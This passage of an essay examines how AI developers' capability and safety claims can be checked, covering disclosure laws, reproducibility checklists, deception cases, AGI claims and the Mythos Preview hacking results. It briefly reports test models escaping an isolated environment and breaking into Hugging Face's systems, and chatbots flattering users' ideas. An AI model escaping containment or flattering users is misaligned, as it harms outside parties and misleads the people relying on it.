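To examine accuracy, Shen and colleagues look at food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up on random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Checking a statement about training data is harder than measuring vitamins, and Shen and colleagues think few agencies have the experts to do it.

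AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The state can seek penalties under its unfair competition law, but only up to $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for some transparency failures. An honest summary could also help copyright owners sue, so a company may decide it is cheaper to disclose too little.

SB 53 avoids some of these problems because it has a named enforcer and much larger penalties. But the attorney general still has to discover that a claim about a model's abilities is false, which is difficult to do from a public model card. The Illinois audits could help if the auditors can rerun tests. For ordinary capability claims, rivals may be the best enforcers, because they have the expertise and a reason to complain. US law lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola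 over how it labelled a pomegranate drink.

Few customers will read a 200-page system card, so Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for others. Some writers already do this. Two days after the launch of Fable 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a long review of its system card (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), which covered METR's findings and sharply disputed Anthropic's treatment of one threat. Such a reviewer can catch weak reasoning but can't check numbers without the underlying data.

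### Academics, start-ups and hobbyists

Independent developers face few of these legal duties, but conferences, hosting sites and prizes have their own rules. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging code submission in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2020) reports that nearly 75% of accepted papers came with code that year, up from less than half the year before. Authors now state on the checklist whether their claims match their results, whether they report error bars, and how much computing power they used. They can answer "no" if they give a reason.

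A paper can pass this checklist without anyone running its code, so the checklist wouldn't catch the mismatched numbers that *ReproBridge* found. Artifact review goes further because a committee tries to use the submitted artifacts. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose artifacts are available, work properly, or are well enough documented to reuse. It also awards badges for results that another team has reproduced or replicated. Volunteers do most of this reviewing and can't retrain a large model.

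On Hugging Face, a model's card is the README file in its repository, and the developer can leave any part of it blank. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 of these cards. They found that developers filled in the training section most often, and that evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among the sections most often left empty. Even a complete table of scores may be wrong, as Reflection 70B's was.

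Prizes can offer a stronger incentive to publish. ARC Prize pays only entrants who publish their solutions under an open license. In its 2024 contest, the team MindsAI had the highest score but gave up the prize by choosing not to publish. The winning entry, which others could study, scored about two points lower. This approach works for a contest with hidden questions and fixed hardware, but a company with a valuable product would probably turn down the money, as MindsAI did.

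People working alone with a chatbot have nobody to review their work, and the chatbot may praise whatever they show it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user eggsyntax, advises them to try to prove themselves wrong before they contact experts. It recommends giving a plain summary to a different model in a new conversation, without revealing that the idea is theirs, and asking for harsh criticism. If the idea survives, the post recommends writing down a prediction that could fail and testing it.

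The title is less safe as a general rule than it was in 2025, since AI has solved famous open problems and a non-mathematician's request led to Anthropic's August result on the zeta function. But the advice still makes sense. A second chatbot can share the first one's mistakes, so its approval is weak evidence. A proof that Lean accepts or a program that strangers can run is much stronger evidence, and searching for earlier work can prevent the kind of mistake Kevin Weil made with the Erdős problems.

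### A minimum release

None of these norms covers every failure in the cases above. A release that did would contain the following:

| What to release | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, including the task and the number of attempts allowed | Viewers thought Devin had done the job the client posted |
| The name or hash of the tested checkpoint, and whether users can get it | Meta's rating for Llama 4 came from a version it didn't release |
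| The code commit and a command that repeats the measurement | Cursor linked to a version of FastRender that didn't build |
| A method description complete enough to implement | Nobody could tell how SubQ selects tokens |
| Every prompt, tool, limit and reasoning setting | Readers compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses |
| The number of questions and runs, with a margin of error | Small AIME gains turned out to be within chance |
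| A count of all attempts and versions, including failures | An unreliable system looks reliable in a chosen clip |
| The individual answers and the grading code | Sakana missed a flaw in its correctness check |
| A baseline tested under the same conditions | Papers understated how good their untrained models were |
| Who had the test questions, and a search for them in the training data | Qwen could complete MATH-500 questions from memory |
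| A log of human help, time and cost | A proof can't confirm that it took 88 hours |
| A dated change log with old and new values | OpenAI's scores for Astra changed within hours without explanation |

Most of this documentation fits in a few text files. A hobbyist who uses a hosted model can't identify the checkpoint, but can record the model's name, the date and the settings, and save every answer. A company that keeps its weights secret can publish their hash and let an outside tester rerun a sample of the questions. If some answers would be dangerous to publish, the company can follow STREAM and have an independent body read them and publish a statement.

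A developer that claims only a single success can skip the error margins.

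## What unverifiable claims do to investors, policy and safety

A developer can announce a result in a day, but checking it takes longer. Cursor's browser announcement had been up for two days before anyone reported that the code didn't build. Carl Brown's analysis of the Devin video came after about a month, and Answer.AI's account of using Devin came after ten months.

Investors often fund AI companies before outsiders can test their claims. About six weeks after Devin's launch, news outlets reported that Cognition had raised $175 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Almost nobody outside the company had been able to test the product by then, though private evidence, rather than the launch video, may have persuaded the investors.

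Even an accurate claim can move markets before people understand it. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Many news stories had compared DeepSeek's training cost of roughly $6 million with the billions that US companies were spending. DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier and said it excluded earlier research and experiments.

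Suppose an overstatement brings a developer a gain G straight away. With probability q, someone later exposes it, which costs the developer L. Overstating pays if

G > q × L.

If outsiders expose one overstatement in five, the loss from exposure has to be more than five times the gain from overstating to deter anyone. When nobody can check a claim, the chance of exposure is close to zero, and even a huge penalty has little effect. A developer that keeps its logs and test questions private lowers that chance, whatever its reason. Laboratories that expect to sell to the same customers for years have more to lose from exposure, so the temptation to overstate is probably greatest for a start-up that needs money soon.

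### Investors and customers

US law already forbids many false claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against those that mislead investors.

| Company | Claim | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had never built this | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
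| Global Predictions (SEC) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation (SEC) | Its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help | Order without a fine, January 2025 |
| Nate (SEC and federal prosecutors) | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contract workers made the purchases by hand | Fraud charges against founder Albert Saniger, April 2025 |
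| DoNotPay (FTC) | It sold a "robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer | $193,000 and a final order, February 2025 |
| Workado (FTC) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Accuracy on general text was 53% | Final order without a fine, August 2025 |

Workado's claim was the easiest to check. Anyone with a few hundred texts of known origin could have measured the detector's accuracy, which was barely better than chance. Nate's customers couldn't have checked its automation claim, because a purchase looks the same whether software or a person fills in the form. Investors would have needed the company's internal records. Prosecutors say the true automation rate was effectively zero, and Nate had raised more than $42 million.

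The fines in the table are small compared with what a successful start-up can raise. The agencies mostly pursued small companies, and none of these cases concerned a leading laboratory's benchmark scores.

Federal policy has since become friendlier to AI companies. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the commission set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. But the FTC doesn't seem to have given up on ordinary deception cases. The Rytr case wasn't about exaggerated capabilities, and in August 2025 the agency finalized its order against Workado and sued Air AI over its marketing claims.

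The law can encourage companies to make vague claims instead of testable ones, and enforcement can't fix that weakness. Courts generally treat vague boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable buyer would rely on, while a company that gives a specific false number can face legal action. A careful lawyer might therefore prefer "a new generation of intelligence" to a score that someone could test.

### A claim with no agreed test

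OpenAI's statement about the "AGI era" was one of the vaguer claims. Axios reported that at the Astra briefing, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether the model met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

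It used to have a more definite meaning in OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI had agreed that Microsoft would lose rights to its technology once it achieved AGI, so the two companies needed some way of telling when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the changes:

- OpenAI's 2018 charter set out the definition based on economically valuable work.
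- A 2023 agreement, which reporters learned about in December 2024, required systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit for early investors.
- From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI.
- In April 2026, the companies made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the words of OpenAI (2026). Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

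The profit test was a strange measure of intelligence, but an accountant could have applied it. The panel in the October 2025 terms OpenAI published would have been better. OpenAI's revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft would have lasted until the panel verified AGI, so Microsoft had a financial reason to contest a premature declaration. By the time Brockman spoke in September, no payment depended on whether AGI had been reached, and no panel had to agree with him.

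Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Hanna and Bender (2025) had already argued in *The Myth of AGI* that its definitions mostly suit the financial interests of the organizations trying to build it. Five weeks after the launch, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported outside evaluators' complaints that inflated scores and opaque testing made it hard to tell how reliable Astra was. These critics have good reasons for doubt, but they can't refute Brockman because he didn't specify any result that would prove him wrong.

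An independent evaluator could test the charter's definition by choosing a sample of jobs in advance, weighting them by total wages, and having judges compare people's work with the model's without knowing which was which. The result would depend on the jobs sampled and the length of each task, but people could at least argue about those choices.

### Advice to governments

Governments have no guaranteed way to check such a claim before a launch. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US review Brockman cited is voluntary and is not an approval, and that Europe has no check before release.

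Companies also make claims directly to lawmakers. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, which is that people can't see how a model reaches its answers. Researchers hadn't solved the problem, though a solution would have removed one argument for regulating AI. A committee member without a specialist to ask would have had trouble spotting the mistake.

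*Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, a September 2026 column in MIT Technology Review, warns policymakers about this kind of influence (Gebru and Bender, 2026). Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist, review that summer's announcements about hacking and mathematics and argue that the claims repeatedly looked weaker after specialists examined them. In their view, the hacking incidents were better explained by poor security practices, and the mathematical results were less original than they first seemed. They also object to terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models", which make a product sound powerful while drawing attention away from the company responsible for it. They want officials to resist the companies' sense of urgency and rely on independent experts.

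Their skepticism about mathematics now looks mistaken. Two months later, independent checks confirmed the AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. But an official who had followed their advice and asked specialists would have gotten the right answer in that case too.

Many mathematicians had given governments similar advice in June. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, had 4,445 signatories by late November. In a section headed "Don't believe the hype", it says technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It asks policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, rather than rely on press releases or popular reporting.

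The declaration also says the damage begins when companies announce results in press releases or blog posts, often without a paper, and seek publicity "on market timelines" before other mathematicians can evaluate the work. Reports then give too much credit to the AI and too little to the people whose earlier work made the result possible. Readers take success at a particular mathematical task as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning. The declaration recommends that professional societies prepare for major results announced in unusual ways, and that mathematical organizations and nonprofit funders support research laboratories that don't depend on industry for money. It also asks governments to invest in public computing infrastructure.

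However, experts have their own interests. AI threatens the status and jobs of some of the mathematicians who signed, and they don't all agree about what counts as progress. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, issued a separate declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, 2026). In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that it may take many people to interpret an AI's proof, as it has for some human ones. An official can expect specialists to agree on whether a proof is correct, but should ask several of them what it means for the future of research.

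The industry's vocabulary can reach governments faster than expert advice. On September 22, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would officially call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, guesses that Trump simply disliked the word "artificial". There is no evidence that OpenAI's announcement influenced him, but the new name implies an ability that has no agreed measure.

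### Errors in both directions

Overestimating and underestimating a model are both dangerous in safety work. A developer that overstates a threat can lead others to spend money and time on unnecessary precautions and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

Suppose one new model in ten is truly dangerous and developers warn about every one of these. If they also issue a warning for one in ten of the harmless models, a warning is right 53% of the time:

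0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53.

If half of the harmless models get warnings, only 18% of warnings are right. A precaution that would fully prevent the harm is still worth taking if it costs less than 18% of the damage expected if the warning is right. But few people do this calculation, and after several false alarms many will ignore the next warning.

When a developer understates what a model can do, others are left unprepared. The developer may have underestimated the model by testing it badly, as some laboratories did in 2025, or may be keeping quiet about its abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face couldn't have prepared for the abilities of models that the public hadn't seen. Gebru and Bender blame OpenAI's security practices more than the models' abilities. Even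 if they're right, the break-in shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer announces it.

OpenAI was more open about the risk before it launched Astra. It rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level under its safety rules, and slowed the release to do more testing. It also restricted the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, which makes the rating harder for anyone else to check.

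### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, along with samples of the model's writing. It withheld the full model, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abusive messages. It released a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI disclosed more about its samples than many companies do now. The best-known one, a news story about unicorns that speak English, came with a note that it had taken ten tries. OpenAI also said the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data.

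Even so, critics accused OpenAI of hype. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and Caltech, complained that it was spreading fear while preventing other researchers from reproducing the work. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full-size model, two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

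When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a survey by Cornell researchers in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version released in August scored 6.72, so withholding the full model for a few more months probably prevented very little misuse.

OpenAI was right about the type of risk, since people later used language models for spam and propaganda, but it was wrong, or at least early, about how dangerous this model was. The delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text, but it also gave skeptics an example to cite whenever a laboratory said a model was too dangerous to release.

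### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software flaws and could turn many of them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access to a group of technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could fix their products first, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public.

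One of Anthropic's most widely repeated figures is that Mythos Preview produced a working attack on an older version of the Firefox browser in about 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test left out some of the browser's defenses, and nearly all the successful attacks used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model's success rate for a complete attack fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published both results, but someone who saw only the 72% figure would have badly overestimated the danger to people using an up-to-date browser.

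Outside testers still found the model powerful. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With so few attempts, the true completion rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders.

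Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had less reason to exaggerate, since the flaws were in its own product. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in one release of the browser. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in an earlier release. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. The HAWK attack in July was further evidence of the model's ability, and any cryptographer could check it.

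Critics asked whether other models could have done the same. The security company AISLE gave small, cheap open-weight models code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. All eight models spotted one of the most prominent flaws. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and much of the difficulty lies in finding the right few lines among millions. The test makes the ability to spot these flaws look less exclusive, but it doesn't show that a small model could have found them unaided.

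By November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in Anthropic's ledger of its models' findings as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so about 4% of those reported were marked as fixed. Critics took the low rate as a sign that the findings were less useful than Anthropic had suggested. It could also mean that volunteers can't keep up with thousands of reports, and the reviewers Anthropic hired confirmed most of the findings they checked.

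Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the 217 in the ledger, so the ledger must leave out many fixes or record them late. It also covers flaws found by Claude models generally, so it can't be used to determine how much Mythos Preview added.

### Precaution or marketing

Anthropic had a strong reason not to publish everything, because the best evidence for its claim would also have been instructions for attacking unpatched software. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and attackers need only one unfixed flaw. A few months of restricted access gives defenders a head start. It also reduces the developer's sales, and telling business customers that a product is dangerous is an unusual way to market it.

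By contrast, Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction signal to investors that a company's work is extremely important and deserves enormous sums. Merchant likewise thinks the story of all-powerful AI positions Anthropic and OpenAI to make huge profits. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can attract attention by withholding a model while avoiding the embarrassment Meta suffered when thousands of people tried Galactica. Outsiders cannot tell whether the withheld model was ready for release.

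Both explanations can be true of the same announcement, since a sincere warning can also be good for business. Some kinds of evidence would still help to separate them:

| Evidence | More likely if precaution drives the secrecy | More likely if marketing does |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Maintainers, government testers and known critics | Mainly customers and admirers |
| Conditions for release | The developer publishes them in advance and keeps to them | They change when a competitor launches |
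| Comparison with public models | The same test shows a large gap | The developer avoids the test or doesn't publish it |
| Hidden findings | The developer reveals them on schedule, including mistakes | They stay hidden after the flaws are fixed |
| Safeguards after release | They remain even when they annoy customers | They disappear once sales begin |

For Mythos Preview, the evidence on access and safeguards favors precaution over publicity as Anthropic's motive. A government institute tested the model, and software makers used it to fix real flaws. When Anthropic later sold Fable 5 to the public, it kept filters that blocked or redirected so many prompts that they spoiled some benchmark tests, which would be a poor way to seek publicity. The evidence on hidden findings is weaker because Anthropic had opened none of the commitments in its announcement by July, though some may not yet have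 been due.

The missing evidence is a fair comparison between Mythos Preview and the best public models. An independent tester would choose programs that no model had examined and give every model the same tools, budget and instructions, with no hints about where to look. Experts would review the reported flaws without knowing which model had found them. The tester could publish the counts, including false alarms, while keeping the flaws secret until maintainers had fixed them. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a large lead for Mythos Preview would support its claim. If the public models did about as well, withholding Mythos Preview would have protected very little.
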